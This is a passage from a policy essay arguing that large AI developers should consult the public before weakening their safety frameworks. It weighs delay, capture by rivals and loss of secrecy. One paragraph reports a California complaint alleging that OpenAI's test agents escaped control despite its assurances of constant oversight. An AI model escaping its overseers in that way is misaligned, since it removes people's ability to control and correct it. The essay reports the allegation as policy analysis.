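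OpenAI itself supports some compulsory rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules on developers' transparency and accountability, and for stronger public institutions that can test models before release. It also says policy should develop "openly and repeatedly". OpenAI was writing about government policy, but the same reasoning would support an open process for changing its own policies.

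### Why compulsion might backfire

The most obvious drawback is delay. The Securities and Exchange Commission can take up to 240 days to decide on an exchange's proposed rule, and a model can be out of date by then. A legislature could avoid much of this delay by letting developers tighten their rules immediately and setting a fixed limit, such as 60 days, for other changes. Sixty days is also short compared with the year Anthropic spent on its 2026 rewrite. Some delay is intended, because it stops a company from weakening a safeguard the week before a launch.

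Rivals could try to capture the process. In 1980 US makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit appealed within the association and lost, because the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. The plastic conduit maker then sued, and the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law.

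A comment process is harder to control by recruiting supporters, because nobody votes. If a rival sends 200 letters demanding an expensive safeguard that the rival already has, the developer can answer the argument once and reject the demand. Submitters should have to say who employs or pays them, so that readers can see when a competitor is behind an objection. Only a regulator should be able to enforce the rule, because rivals could otherwise use lawsuits to block each other's products.

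Publishing the reasons for a change could also help attackers. If a company says it is replacing a filter because a particular trick defeats it, people will try the trick. Commercial secrets raise a similar problem, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's work showed. A law could require the company to publish the rule and the gist of its reasoning, and show the sensitive evidence only to an independent reviewer.

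OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, offers a model for this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes its terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These terms don't give the public the evidence, but they make it harder for a company to use security as an excuse to hide a weak argument.

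The most serious worry about making consultation compulsory is that developers would promise less. A company that must consult whenever it weakens a commitment can avoid the consultation by never making the commitment. Karnofsky made a related argument against rigid promises at Anthropic.

California's lawsuit adds to this incentive. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Whoever is right, a cautious lawyer at another developer might read the complaint and advise the company to publish fewer assurances.

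OpenAI keeps its legal compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond current law (OpenAI, 2026). A comment rule that covered only the compliance document would let the company keep changing its more ambitious promises without asking anyone. If the rule covered both documents, OpenAI might remove the promises that the law didn't require.

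The best answer is a legal minimum for what a framework must contain, including thresholds, safeguards and the conditions for stopping. A company could still avoid a consultation by promising little beyond the minimum, but it would have to have meaningful rules. California's SB 53 sets no such minimum, so adding only a comment rule to it would probably produce vaguer frameworks.

There is a good case for requiring large developers to announce a proposed change and publish how they dealt with each objection before they weaken a framework. The law should cover every published safety commitment, whichever document it appears in. A regulator should be able to send a change back if the company ignored a significant objection, but should not choose the safety threshold itself. Companies could follow the same procedure voluntarily now, which would show legislators how long it takes and whether the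 objections improve the framework.
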